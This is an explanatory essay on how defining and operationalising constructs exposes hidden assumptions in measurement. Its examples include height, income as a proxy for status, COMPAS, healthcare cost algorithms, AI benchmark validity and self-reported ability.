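# How Defining and Operationalising a Construct Exposes Hidden Assumptions in Measurement

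## What a construct is and how it becomes a number

People often want to measure attributes they cannot observe directly, such as a candidate's programming skill, a patient's need for care, a pupil's grasp of algebra or the reasoning ability of an AI model. An attribute of this kind, which has to be inferred from something else, is a *construct*. For example, an examiner can read the programs a candidate writes and time how long they took, but she has to infer the candidate's skill. An *operationalisation* is the stated procedure for turning a construct into a recorded value. For programming skill, the value might be the number of exercises, out of ten, that a candidate solves in an hour.

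Inferring skill from a score requires premises. Solving seven exercises out of ten indicates how skilled a candidate is only if the exercises resemble real programming and the candidate had not already seen the answers. People who use such scores rarely write these premises down. A *hidden assumption* is an unstated claim that must be true for a score to mean what people say it means. Defining the construct and the procedure exactly forces people to write down at least some of these claims, so that others can check them.

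The vocabulary comes from physics and psychology. In 1927 the physicist Percy Bridgman wrote that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations" by which scientists measure it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), most philosophers and psychologists now regard this view as extreme. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) described a construct as a postulated attribute reflected in test performance. In their example, hunger is more than the time since an animal last ate, because animals also differ in how much energy they have spent. Researchers have disputed ever since how far a test may define its own construct.

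### Height and a ruler

Height hardly seems to need any of this, since a person's height is in plain view and a ruler is cheap. Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, a paper that brings the measurement theory of the social sciences to computer scientists, treat it as a construct all the same, because it lets them lay out the parts in a case where nobody doubts that the thing exists. Their starting point is an equation:

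recorded value = true height + error

The nth of several readings is xₙ = h + eₙ, where h is the true height and eₙ is the error, the difference between the reading and the true height. The true height is a *latent variable*, an unrecorded quantity that stands for the construct in the equation. The equation and a description of how the errors behave together form a *measurement model*, which states, usually in equations, how the construct and other causes produce the recorded values.

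A single reading cannot determine a person's height, because the equation has two unknowns. If the ruler reads 170.6 cm, the person may be 170 cm tall with an error of 0.6 cm, or 171 cm tall with an error of −0.4 cm. Estimating h therefore requires an assumption about the errors, usually that they follow a bell curve centred on zero with a small spread. Readings that are too high then offset readings that are too low, and the average of many readings approaches h. If the errors are also independent, the typical error of the average is the typical error of one reading divided by the square root of the number of readings. For example, if one reading has a typical error of 1 cm, the average of four has a typical error of 0.5 cm, and the average of a hundred has a typical error of 0.1 cm.

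Suppose five readings of a barefoot person come out as 170.6, 169.5, 170.2, 169.8 and 169.9. The average is 170.0. Now suppose the same person had kept on shoes with a 3 cm heel. The readings would have been 173.6, 172.5, 173.2, 172.8 and 172.9, with an average of 173.0. Both sets have exactly the same scatter, so nobody could discover the shoes by studying the numbers, and a thousand more readings would only pin down 173.0 more tightly. The equation needs another term:

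xₙ = h + b + eₙ

Here b is *systematic error*, the part that stays the same from one reading to the next, and eₙ is *random error*, the part that varies. Averaging removes e and leaves h + b. Repetition cannot separate h from b, because every pair of values with the same sum predicts the same data. (NCME's *Assessment Glossary*, which the National Council on Measurement in Education publishes for people who work with tests, lists systematic error as one of two meanings of "bias"; the other concerns test scores that are distorted differently for different groups of people.)

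Whether the shoes introduce an error depends on what height means, so b has no value until h is defined. Jacobs and Wallach give the usual understanding, the length from the bottom of the feet to the top of the head when a person stands erect, and on that definition the heels add an error of 3 cm. For someone designing a doorway or a workstation, people's height in their shoes may matter more, and then the heels are part of the construct. Whether hair counts also depends on the definition. For a person who uses a wheelchair, sitting height may be more relevant than standing height, and even an exact reading of standing height would then measure the wrong quantity.

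The assumption that errors average to zero can also be wrong. Jacobs and Wallach list the angle of the ruler, the coarseness of its marks and human slips as sources of error. If the ruler leans and the measurer reads it level with the top of the head, the value is too large whichever way it leans, because the slanted distance is longer than the upright one, so these errors do not cancel. At a lean of five degrees, a person of 170 cm measures about 170.7 cm. Coarse marks can also cause a repeated error. If the ruler is marked only in whole centimetres and a steady-handed measurer rounds to the nearest one, a person of 170.4 cm is recorded as 170 cm every time. Similarly, a person who slouches a little whenever they are measured will always be recorded as too short.

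Systematic error is most harmful when it differs between groups. If everyone is measured in the same 3 cm heels, the differences between their measured heights are still correct, because the extra 3 cm cancels out. But when one group tends to wear higher heels, part of the measured difference between the groups comes from footwear. The same problem arises when people report their own heights instead of being measured.

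### Socioeconomic status and income

A person's socioeconomic status is their social and economic position relative to other people. Researchers can't measure it directly, but they can record income, wealth, education, occupation and so on. The simplest operationalisation is to use just one of these, income, as the measure of socioeconomic status.

Jacobs and Wallach write out the assumptions behind using recorded income to measure status. Let s be a person's status, i their actual income and î their recorded income. The simple measure assumes that s = i (status is the same number as income) and that î = i (the records contain no error). Together these give s = î, so a researcher can take a person's status directly from a payslip. A large part of the trouble is that the researcher can do this without noticing the two assumptions, either of which can fail without the other.

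The records can be wrong. Human Rights Watch, in a report that Jacobs and Wallach cite, described how the British benefits system Universal Credit calculated a claimant's monthly income. The system added up the wages received within a one-month window that began when the person submitted the claim. If someone received £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April, both payments could fall inside one window, and the system would then record a monthly wage of £2,000 and cut the benefit. This error is in measuring income, which most people would call observable, not in measuring status, and a better rule for dating the wages would fix it.

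No such repair is available for s = i. Jacobs and Wallach offer i = 4s² as an alternative, without suggesting that it is the right one. Take three people with incomes of 10,000, 40,000 and 90,000. If status equals income, the gap between the poorest and the middle person is 30,000, and the gap between the middle person and the richest is 50,000. Under i = 4s², their statuses are 50, 100 and 150, so the two gaps are equal. Both versions put the three people in the same order. But a researcher who averages the statuses of a neighbourhood, or asks whether the distance between rich and poor has shrunk, may get different answers from the same incomes, and she could not choose between the versions using more income data alone. A third possibility in the paper is that income varies randomly around status. Then even the order is unreliable, because two people of equal status can earn different amounts.

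Income is also a poor guide to some people's status. An artist with a large fortune and a small income should have a higher status than her income suggests. Recording her income every month for ten years without a mistake would still place her too low.

A measure of status can include more than income. The version from the National Committee on Vital and Health Statistics, an American advisory body, adds wealth, education, occupation, economic pressure, location and family size. This would probably describe the artist better, but somebody then has to decide how many years of schooling count for as much as a given amount of savings. Jacobs and Wallach use existing terms for the contrast with height. Measurement with a ruler is *representational*, because the numbers represent relations between physical objects. Measurement of status is *pragmatic*, because people design it to capture certain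 aspects of a phenomenon for a certain purpose. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since the question about shoes was already a question about purpose. But once someone has settled what height means, physics determines how a person corresponds to the marks on a ruler, while the connection between status and income remains a choice that somebody has to defend.

### Reliability and validity

*Reliability* is the degree to which repeated or equivalent measurements of an unchanged thing agree. *Validity* is the degree to which evidence and theory support a stated interpretation of a score. People easily confuse the two, but a faulty bathroom scale can be reliable without its readings being valid as measures of weight, if it is wrong by the same amount every time.

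If a scale always reads 2 kg too high, a woman who weighs 70 kg will see 72.0 kg each of the three times she steps on it. The readings are wrong even though they agree perfectly.

The arithmetic of reliability explains why agreement is no help here. In classical test theory, the older standard theory of test scores, an observed score is, as NCME defines it, the sum of a true score and an independent random error. Reliability then has a formula, in which variance is the usual statistical measure of how widely values spread:

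reliability = variance of true values ÷ (variance of true values + variance of random errors)

If the weights of a group of adults have a standard deviation of 15 kg (a variance of 225) and the scale's random error has a standard deviation of 0.5 kg (a variance of 0.25), the reliability is 225 ÷ 225.25, or about 0.999 out of a maximum of 1. The 2 kg that the faulty scale adds to every reading does not affect this result, because adding the same amount to every reading does not change how widely the readings spread. A correct scale of the same make would therefore have the same reliability.

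The formula also implies that reliability depends on the group being measured. If the same scale is used to weigh boxers in a single weight class, whose weights have a standard deviation of only 1 kg, the reliability falls to 1 ÷ 1.25, or 0.8, even though the scale has not changed. A reliability figure from one group may therefore not apply to another.

Validity is a property of an interpretation, not of the instrument. Suppose a scale is always off by 2 kg and shows 72 kg when a woman steps on it. "She weighs 72 kg" is false. "She has lost 3 kg since March" may still be correct if she used the same scale both times, because the error cancels when one reading is subtracted from the other. "She is heavier than her sister" is a safe conclusion if both used this scale, but it could be wrong if the sister used another one and the gap is small. It makes little sense to ask whether the scale is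 valid before saying which of these claims the reading is meant to support.

Poor reliability is also a warning sign. Jacobs and Wallach take an example from Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*. Tim Clifford, a New York City middle school teacher with over 26 years of experience, was scored by a value-added model, which estimates a teacher's effectiveness from changes in students' test scores. He received 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. This is only one case, but it is very hard to believe that his teaching improved that much in a year, and a score that changes this much cannot be a good guide to a lasting skill. Jacobs and Wallach suggest that the developers of Universal Credit might have caught its fault with a similar check, by testing whether a claimant's measured income stayed the same whatever day the window opened.

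However, readings can disagree without any fault in the measure. Most people get shorter as they age, so two accurate readings of height taken decades apart should differ. In tests of knowledge, the first sitting can also alter the second, because people remember the questions. Judging a measure by whether its readings agree assumes that the thing measured has not changed, and with people that assumption often needs checking.

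Jacobs and Wallach compare reliability to precision in statistics, meaning low variance, and validity to the absence of bias. The comparison is exact for the scale. It fits income and status less well, because subtracting a fixed sum from the artist's income would not give her status. Income leaves out part of status, and how much it leaves out varies from person to person.

The scale has another advantage over most measures of people because its owner can find the fault. She can put a 10 kg reference weight on it and see that it reads 12. This check requires an object whose weight she already knows, and no such reference object exists for socioeconomic status or programming skill. Cronbach and Meehl thought the thermometer offered a way forward. People first judged heat by touch, and they came to trust mercury partly because it roughly agreed with touch. Observers using mercury also agreed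 well with one another, and samples of the same material melted at almost the same reading. Physicists eventually had a theory of moving particles that explained why mercury expands with heat, and touch came to play only a minor role. Cronbach and Meehl saw the same course in intelligence testing. The Binet scale first won acceptance because children's scores tended to match their teachers' judgements, and psychologists later trusted the score over the teacher. The parallel is weaker than they made it sound, because a worked-out physical theory supported the thermometer when it replaced touch, and they named nothing comparable supporting the intelligence test.

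## How a written definition brings assumptions to light

An employer can't check a hiring test against programmers whose skill is already known, but she can examine the reasoning that leads from "skill" to a number. Once she has written out each step, she can ask what must be true for the next step to follow, and what she would see if that assumption were false.

### From a loose idea to a number

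*Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) divides measurement into four levels, adapting a scheme that Robert Adcock and David Collier published in a political science journal in 2001. The *background concept* is everything people mean by a word. The *systematised concept* is one explicit definition, which includes the observable signs to look for and a rule for combining them. The *measurement instrument* is whatever people use to record those signs, such as a questionnaire, a set of instructions for markers or a scoring rule. The *measurements* are the values they record with it.

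Their running example is text that demeans social groups, in the output of software built on a language model (an AI model that generates text). The background concept covers every social group and every idea of what is demeaning. To systematise it, a team might choose women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and then list linguistic patterns to look for, such as likening a group to an animal or a disease. The team would define the extent of demeaning text in a piece of output as the number of times these patterns occur in it. It would then choose who does the counting. This could be sociolinguists, members of the three groups or paid online workers, and each would need different instructions.

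More people can argue about a definition when it is separate from the instrument. A disabled reader can look down the list of patterns and object that it omits calling disabled people "inspirational", an omission Wallach and colleagues use as an example. She would have great difficulty finding the same omission inside a trained classifier, a program that sorts text into categories.

In machine learning, according to Wallach and colleagues, researchers often seem to go straight from the background concept to the instrument. Their examples are StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks (standard sets of test items with a scoring rule) for stereotyping by language models. Each came with a general definition of a stereotype and relied on online workers to apply it. The definitions left open whether a factually accurate generalisation about a group is a stereotype, so each worker had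 to decide, and the scores may mix incompatible answers.

### A rating from 1 to 5

Suppose a company wants to measure applicants' ability to write Python programs. Its application form has one question on the subject: "How good are you at writing Python programs, from 1 (beginner) to 5 (expert)?" The company interviews everyone who answers 4 or 5.

The background concept of programming skill includes writing short scripts, repairing other people's code, designing large systems and getting a correct program out of an AI assistant. A company hiring programmers has to narrow this down. It might define the skill as the ability to write a program of up to a hundred lines that meets a written specification, working alone for an hour without an AI assistant. This definition assumes that such tasks are the ones that matter in the job. If the company's programmers spend most of the week repairing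 ten-year-old code with an AI assistant, the definition is wrong, and the company can find this out by talking to them before anyone applies.

The step from the definition to the form is weaker. It assumes that the rating rises and falls with the defined ability and little else. Comparing the two texts raises a doubt about this, because the definition mentions an hour, a specification and working without an assistant, and the question on the form mentions none of these. If the doubt is justified, applicants who perform equally well on such tasks will rate themselves differently.

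Even a good question can produce bad measurements if people do not use it as its designers intended. If one version of the web page opens with 3 already selected, it will probably collect more threes, whoever fills it in. The company could compare the answers from the two versions.

Most of the hidden assumptions are in the step from the definition to the rating, and the interview rule adds one about the job. Written out, with an observation that would count against each, they look like this:

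| Assumption | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| *Shared meaning:* applicants mean the same thing by "4". | Graduates and self-taught programmers solve equally many tasks, but the graduates' ratings are a point higher. |
| *Self-knowledge:* applicants know how well they program. | Ratings from an anonymous survey, with no job at stake, bear little relation to the number of tasks people solve. |
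| *Candour:* applicants enter the rating they believe. | The same people rate themselves higher on the application form than in the anonymous survey. |
| *Equal steps:* the gap in ability between 1 and 2 is the same as between 4 and 5. | People who answer 2 solve one more task than people who answer 1, but people who answer 5 solve six more than people who answer 4. |
| *Relevance:* a higher rating means better work in the job. | In a trial where the company hires without looking at the ratings, people who answered 5 do no better work than people who answered 3. |

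Psychologists have a formal version of the assumption about shared meaning. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, set it out for personality tests, and it carries over to the Python rating. Let x be the rating and k the person's actual skill:

x = α + λk + e

Here α is the starting level of the ratings, λ is how much the rating rises for each unit of skill, and e is random error. Suppose skill runs from 0 to 10 and λ is 0.4 for everybody, but α is 1 for graduates and 0 for self-taught programmers. A graduate with a skill of 7.5 will then typically answer 4 and get an interview, while an equally skilled self-taught programmer will typically answer 3 and not get one.

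The question has *measurement invariance* if, among people with the same level of skill, the ratings have the same distribution in every group. In symbols, F(x | k, g) = F(x | k), where F is the distribution of ratings x, k is skill and g is the group. Sühr and colleagues call this a necessary condition for comparing groups. They say that when it fails, either the test is flawed or the construct differs between the groups.

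The company can't check invariance with a single question, because a lower average rating could come from a lower α or from less skill. With several questions (on writing functions, finding faults and so on), it could use confirmatory factor analysis, a statistical method that estimates α and λ for each question and compares them between groups. This would reveal a group that is unusually modest about finding faults, but not one that is equally modest about everything. If all the questions respond equally to skill, a uniform shift in the answers looks the same as a difference in skill, so the company needs to see some programs to tell them apart.

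The form also doesn't show whether an inflated rating comes from a lack of self-knowledge or a lack of candour. An applicant who believes she is a 3 but enters 4 gives the same answer as one who wrongly believes he is a 4. A good deal of evidence suggests that people misjudge their own abilities. An anonymous survey appears twice in the table because it removes one reason to exaggerate, but this assumes that people believe it is anonymous.

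Not every use of the ratings needs every assumption. The company can interview everyone who answers 4 or 5 without assuming equal steps between ratings, because it only checks whether each rating is at least 4. It does need that assumption to report that the average rating rose from 3.0 to 3.4 this year. Relevance is hard to test if the company hires only people who answered 4 or 5. It never sees how the others would have worked, and a weak relation between ratings and performance among its staff may only reflect how similar their ratings are. The table therefore specifies a trial run without regard to the ratings.

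An observation is a useful test of an assumption only if it would probably come out differently if the assumption were false. Sühr and colleagues criticise studies that give a language model a human personality test, find average scores close to the human average, and treat this as evidence that the model has a human-like personality. On a scale from 1 to 5, human averages in one reference sample lay between 2.89 and 3.66. Some questions in such tests are reverse-scored, so a model that chose the same option every time could also score near the middle. Similarly, the company would learn almost nothing from an average Python rating of 3 about whether applicants know their own ability.

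### Three sentences nobody wrote down

Health systems in the United States use commercial software to identify patients with complex health problems for programmes that give them extra help. The stated aim is to pick those with the greatest need for care, on the view that they will benefit most, but the software predicts how much each patient will cost. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Using predicted cost to measure need relied on the unstated assumption that equally ill patients cost equal amounts.

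Defining health need as health care cost assumes that people who are equally sick cost the same to treat. This is false wherever some patients have less access to care. If two people each need ten appointments at $200, and one gets nine while the other gets six, their costs are $1,800 and $1,200. Software that predicts both costs exactly will still rank the second person as less needy. Its developers could not find this fault by checking how accurately it predicts costs. They would have to compare costs with some other sign of illness. In the product that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, 17.7% of the patients selected for extra help were Black. By their calculation, correcting the disparity would raise this to 46.5%.

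A later analysis of the data they released, *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023), compares simple and complex models that predict future cost. It judges both by whether patients have at least three chronic diseases in the following year. It concludes that if cost is the only available target, leaving out some of the information about patients can make the selection both more accurate and more equitable. A plausible reason is that the extra information helps a model predict the part of cost that comes from access to care. The count of chronic diseases also relies on an unwritten assumption, that doctors are equally likely to diagnose any two equally ill people, but a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have a disease that nobody has recorded.

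Jacobs and Wallach report that the documentation for COMPAS, software that scores American defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending, defines recidivism, or a return to crime, as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years". A written definition alone doesn't expose the assumption behind it. Somebody also has to ask how arrests are connected to crimes, because police sometimes arrest innocent people and many crimes lead to no arrest. Anyone who uses arrests to measure reoffending assumes that police are equally likely to arrest any two people who have behaved in the same way.

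Suppose the sentence is false. In each of two districts, 200 out of every 1,000 released defendants commit a new crime, but police catch half of the offenders in one district and a quarter in the other, and they arrest nobody by mistake. The records will show 100 rearrests per 1,000 in the first district and 50 in the second. Software that predicted arrest perfectly would rate defendants in the first district as twice the risk, although both groups reoffend at the same rate. This assumption is harder to test than the one about cost, because courts have no record of undetected crimes. But the makers could avoid it by claiming only to predict "risk of arrest within two years", which is what the software does. A judge who read that phrase might wonder how much the score should affect a defendant's sentence.

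The definition behind Universal Credit, the British benefits system, was sound, but its instrument relied on an unwritten assumption that the wages arriving in any one-month window are one month's wages. As a result, the system sometimes counted two monthly wages as one. Anyone could have checked the assumption with a calendar. Someone paid every four weeks receives thirteen payments a year, so at least one of the twelve monthly windows must contain two. Jacobs and Wallach note that many claimants, especially those with irregular pay schedules, received substantially less than they were entitled to.

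### How often AI benchmarks define what they measure

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) provides the largest count of how often researchers take the first step of defining what they measure. Its 29 expert reviewers read 445 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 that introduced benchmarks for language models. They found that 348 of the papers (78.2%) explicitly defined the ability or behaviour the benchmark was meant to measure.

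The reviewers judged 52.2% of the definitions that papers gave to be widely agreed and 47.8% to be contested. An appendix instead lists 225 contested, 203 widely agreed and 27 with no definition. The figures probably differ because the appendix also covers papers that gave no definition, since a reviewer can judge that people disagree about "reasoning" even if the paper never defines it. The appendix counts also add up to slightly more than 445, so they are best treated as approximate.

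Defining a construct is easier than showing that a benchmark measures it, and only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence or an argument that their benchmark did. In the appendix, the reviewers found the papers' claims consistent with the scope of the definition in 435 cases and inconsistent in 18. The low number of inconsistencies is only partly reassuring, because few claims would conflict with a vague definition.

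Deciding whether a paper has defined something takes judgement. Bean and colleagues had a random sample of 46 papers reviewed twice, and the average agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The review also excludes benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Its counts don't support the strong conclusion that Branford and Kraft (2026) draw from it in *The Benchmark Trap*, that the lack of validation makes many benchmarks "largely useless". A benchmark may still be good if its authors never argued for its validity, though they have given its users no reason to think so.

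GSM8K is a benchmark of school mathematics problems that Bean and colleagues regard as generally valid. Its creators present it as a way to probe informal reasoning, and they say that its difficulty comes from both reading comprehension and logical reasoning. A reader can see from this definition that a model may fail a problem because of poor reading comprehension rather than poor reasoning. Bean and colleagues recommend rating how much of each skill a problem requires, so that users can tell the two kinds of failure apart.

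BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, can mislead in the same way. For example, a model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly, but the accuracy score treats both as the same error. Using the score to measure bias therefore relies on the unwritten assumption that a model answers wrongly because it is biased.

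*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested this by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks and comparing how the benchmarks ranked the models. The ranking by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with the rankings from reasoning benchmarks than with those from other bias benchmarks (the average correlation was 0.15 higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.23). This fits the suspicion that the score partly reflects reasoning, although a correlation between rankings can't show why any particular model chose John.

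The same data include benchmarks for two loosely defined constructs, bias and refusal of harmful requests. Two benchmarks with the same label often ranked the models in unrelated or even opposite orders. Some of them may be bad measures. Their creators may also have meant different things by "bias" or "refusal", in which case two good measures could disagree. Desai and colleagues point out that it is difficult to tell which explanation is right without a precise account of the intended concept.

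### When the test is the definition

A strict operationalist would say that this whole search is mistaken. Suppose the company defines "Python ability" as the number an applicant enters on the form. Then an applicant who enters 5 has a Python ability of 5. She can't have misjudged or exaggerated her ability, because it is nothing more than that number. The number also means the same thing for every applicant, and the steps are equal because each is one point. Four of the five assumptions in the table disappear, leaving only relevance to the job.

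Strict operationalism is consistent and helps avoid overclaiming. Relabelling a COMPAS score as "risk of arrest" is a step towards it. But the company wants to know who can write programs, and a 5 will predict that only if applicants know how well they program, say so truthfully and mean roughly the same thing by a 5. The company still needs these assumptions, but they are now part of the claim that the score is relevant rather than part of the definition. Strict operationalism also makes it impossible to improve a test. If the company replaces its scale with one from 1 to 10, it is measuring a different attribute, so it makes no sense to ask which scale measures Python ability better.

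Cronbach and Meehl accepted part of the operationalist's point. In a passage that Branford and Kraft quote, they wrote that construct validation applies when people interpret a test as a measure of something "not 'operationally defined'". Anyone who means only the number doesn't need it. For everyone else, they proposed a *nomological network*, a set of predictions about how the construct relates to other things. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *The Measurement Revolution?*, a review for economists, explain that theory should imply what a measure correlates with, what it is distinct from and how stable it is. In the company's case, the ratings should go up with the number of tasks solved and with colleagues' opinions of a person's code. They should be less closely related to general self-confidence, and they should change little over a month in which nobody has studied.

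A single result of this kind rules out only some of the things that the ratings might be measuring. A failed prediction is also ambiguous because, as Dell and Rambachan note, the theory may be wrong rather than the measure. If the ratings are unrelated to years of experience, the ratings may be poor, or many people may program for years without getting better.

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) argues that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test results. On this account, a company cannot create an attribute by announcing a procedure, and no number of correlations can replace the causal claim. The company could test that claim by teaching Python to one group for six months and giving another group an impressive certificate without any lessons. If the ratings rose equally in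 both groups, something other than ability would be raising them.

Their causal condition suits skills better than it suits some other constructs. Illness does raise medical costs, so the condition alone does not rule out cost as a measure of illness. Cost was a poor measure because it also depended on access to care. Socioeconomic status does not cause a person's income in the way that skill causes a correct program, since income is part of what that status consists of. Wallach and colleagues allow for both cases by asking whoever defines a concept to explain whether it causes its observable signs or is defined by them. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies and which combines five signs that need not correlate with one another. For such a composite, the operationalist is nearly right, although somebody still has to defend the choice of signs.

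### Constructs that people dispute

Careful definitions do not settle every disagreement. Fairness is an *essentially contested* construct, meaning that people understand it in several ways, some of which conflict. For example, the journalist Julia Angwin and her colleagues called COMPAS unfair because it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Northpointe, the company that made the software, replied that it was fair because Black and white defendants rated as high risk were equally likely to reoffend.

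Both statements can be true at once, as in this made-up case of two groups of 100 defendants. In group A, 60 people reoffend, and the software rates 60 people as high risk, 45 of whom reoffend. In group B, 20 people reoffend, and the software rates 20 people as high risk, 15 of whom reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend, among those rated high risk | 45 of 60 (75%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
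| Rated high risk, among those who reoffend | 45 of 60 (75%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Rated high risk, among those who do not reoffend | 15 of 40 (37.5%) | 5 of 80 (6.25%) |

A high rating means the same thing in both groups, which is what Northpointe claimed for its software. But among people who will not reoffend, those in group A are six times as likely to get a high rating as those in group B. Angwin's team objected to this kind of inequality. Several researchers have proved that software like COMPAS cannot satisfy both definitions when the groups reoffend at different rates.

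More data would not help choose between them. Jacobs and Wallach argue that the choice is about values, and that stating it only in mathematics hides it from the people it affects most. A written definition can still show the two sides that they agree about how the software behaves but disagree about what a defendant is owed.

Dell and Rambachan observe that a researcher can now have an AI model draft many plausible definitions of a contested concept, such as economic policy uncertainty, each with a slightly different boundary. They see this as an advantage because a researcher with twenty candidates has to say how they differ. The model can't determine which definition answers her question.

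### Assumptions that everyone in the room shares

Writing down a definition won't expose an assumption that everyone working on it takes for granted, however careful they are, because nobody will think to state it. The two sides in the COMPAS dispute disagreed about fairness, but both of their definitions require a record of who reoffended, and the readily available record shows who was arrested.

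Jacobs (2021) argues in *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* that assumptions are decisions and reflect the values and circumstances of the people who make them. In her example, a company measures employee quality by average salary over the past three years. This measure will seem obvious to managers who believe that pay follows merit. An employee who has been underpaid for years will probably see at once that it turns existing pay gaps between men and women, or between racial groups, into gaps in "quality".

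The origins of AI benchmarks give some reason for concern. Branford and Kraft cite an analysis by Kraft and two other researchers of 20 question-answering benchmarks. Elite Western institutions had created most of the popular ones, and several contained disproportionately many questions about men and about Western places. A team could easily check every answer without ever considering which people and places the questions cover.

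Comparing several measures may not expose an assumption they share. Jacobs and Wallach expect COMPAS scores to correlate with those from other software that also treats arrests as crimes, and they warn that such agreement gives a false sense of security. Desai and colleagues found a related effect among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. Sharing a scoring format, such as multiple choice, predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When Desai and colleagues grouped scoring formats only by whether a language model marks the answers, sharing a concept no longer predicted similarity.

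A shared assumption often comes to light when someone uses the instrument on a new population. Sühr and colleagues describe a standard personality test that psychologists calibrated on English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89. Its designers had no reason to write down that respondents would be human, since only humans could have answered. When researchers later gave such tests to language models, the tests still produced scores. Sühr and colleagues compare this to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, where a reading of 0 would not mean that the robot had died.

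## The assumption that people report their abilities honestly

Dating websites publish their users' heights, which researchers can check with a tape measure. In *Separating Fact From Fiction*, Toma, Hancock and Ellison (2008) checked the heights of 40 men and 40 women in New York. They had recruited the participants for a study of self-presentation, without mentioning lies. In the laboratory, each participant received a printout of their own profile and rated the accuracy of every answer from 1 to 5. The researchers then measured the participants' height and weight without shoes or coats and copied their ages from their driving licences.

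Toma and colleagues counted a height as wrong if it was out by more than half an inch, a weight if it was out by more than five pounds, and an age if it was out at all. By these standards, 48% of the daters had misstated their height, 60% their weight and 19% their age, and 81% had misstated at least one of the three. Most of the errors were small. Stated heights were too high or too low by an average of about three quarters of an inch.

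The errors did not cancel out as random errors do. Men added about half an inch to their height on average, and women added much less. (The paper gives 0.57 inches for men and 0.03 for women in one place, and 0.51 and 0.17 in another.) Anyone who used these profiles to estimate how much taller men are than women would therefore overestimate the difference by a third to a half of an inch. Women took an average of 8.5 pounds off their weight, and men only two or three. The error in height may also depend on height itself. Hancock, Toma and Ellison found that short daters exaggerated more than tall ones in *The Truth about Lying in Online Dating Profiles*, a short conference report on the same 80 people, though the statistical evidence for this is weak.

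An inaccurate answer isn't necessarily a lie. As Toma and colleagues point out, a man who believes he weighs 165 pounds when he weighs 170 is wrong without deceiving anyone. They used the accuracy ratings to separate mistakes from lies, because a dater who knows that an answer is false should give it a lower rating. The correlation between the rating and the size of the error was −0.73 for age, −0.30 for weight and −0.22 for height, and they concluded that the errors were most likely intentional.

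For age this is convincing. For height, the ratings account for only about 5% of the variation in the errors, which leaves room for many daters who had no idea that they were wrong. Knowing about an error today is also different from having intended it. Someone who has gained ten pounds since writing a profile would give the weight a low rating without ever having lied. And half an inch is less than the heel of many shoes, so some men may simply think of their height as their height in shoes. (Shoes are a poor explanation for the difference between the sexes, since women's heels are usually at least as high as men's.)

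### Five applicants who enter a 5

A *self-report* is a person's own statement about their abilities or traits. Anyone who takes it at face value relies on the *honest-reporting assumption* that people state their ability as far as they know it. But an accurate self-report requires more than honesty. The respondent has to understand the question as its author meant it, know their own ability, be willing to state it, make an effort to answer, and use the scale as other people do.

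Suppose five people apply to the company that asks applicants to rate their Python programming from 1 to 5. All five are equally good, and the company would rate each of them 3, but they all rate themselves 5.

- Ana thinks the question is about reading Python code, which she does very well.
- Ben has never had anyone test his programs, and he doesn't know how often they fail.
- Chloe knows that she is a 3, and she wants the interview.
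- Dev is on his thirtieth application of the day and clicks the last option on every line.
- Emma gives a 5 to anything that works, in the way that people give five stars to a taxi driver who turned up.

Only Chloe is dishonest. But the company sees the same answer from all five applicants, and if it later sets a programming test, it will find that all five overstated their ability by the same amount. Because this benefits the applicants, it looks like lying, which is probably why people so often mistake the other failures for dishonesty.

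These failures need different remedies. A warning about false statements might change Chloe's answer, but it would not help Ana, Ben or Emma, who believe they have told the truth. A clearer question would help Ana, a description of what each number means would help Emma, a shorter form might help Dev, and Ben needs somebody to run his programs.

*Myths and realities* (Markle and Wang, 2026) uses "faking" for intentional distortion and "response bias" for a wider category that includes unintentional distortion. It also describes self-deception, which is sincerely holding an overly favourable view of oneself. The broadest term is *reporting bias*, the part of a self-report that reflects neither ability nor random error, whatever its cause.

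### How well people know their own abilities

*Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) provides the broadest evidence on self-knowledge. It combined 22 meta-analyses that compared people's ratings of their own ability with test scores, grades, or the judgements of teachers and supervisors. The average correlation was 0.29.

A correlation of 0.29 can be understood through a bet that, of two people picked at random, the one with the higher self-rating is also the more able. If self-ratings and ability both follow bell curves, the bet would win about 59% of the time, against 50% for a coin toss. Zell and Krizan's highest correlation was 0.63, for language competence, at which the bet would win 72% of the time. Their lowest was 0.09, for nonverbal skills, at which it would win 53% of the time. The six results for vocational skills ranged from 0.19 to 0.36.

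People judged themselves more accurately when the question was specific and when the task was familiar, simple and objectively scored. A basketball player can probably say how many free throws she will make out of twenty, but "How athletic are you?" is much harder to answer.

The 0.29 correlation reflects more than self-knowledge. Misread questions, exaggeration and careless clicking all reduce it, as do errors in the grades or supervisors' ratings that the self-ratings are compared with. For example, if the self-ratings and the performance measure each had a reliability of 0.7, a true correlation of 0.40 would appear as 0.28. People may well know their abilities somewhat better than 0.29 implies, but nothing here suggests that they know them well.

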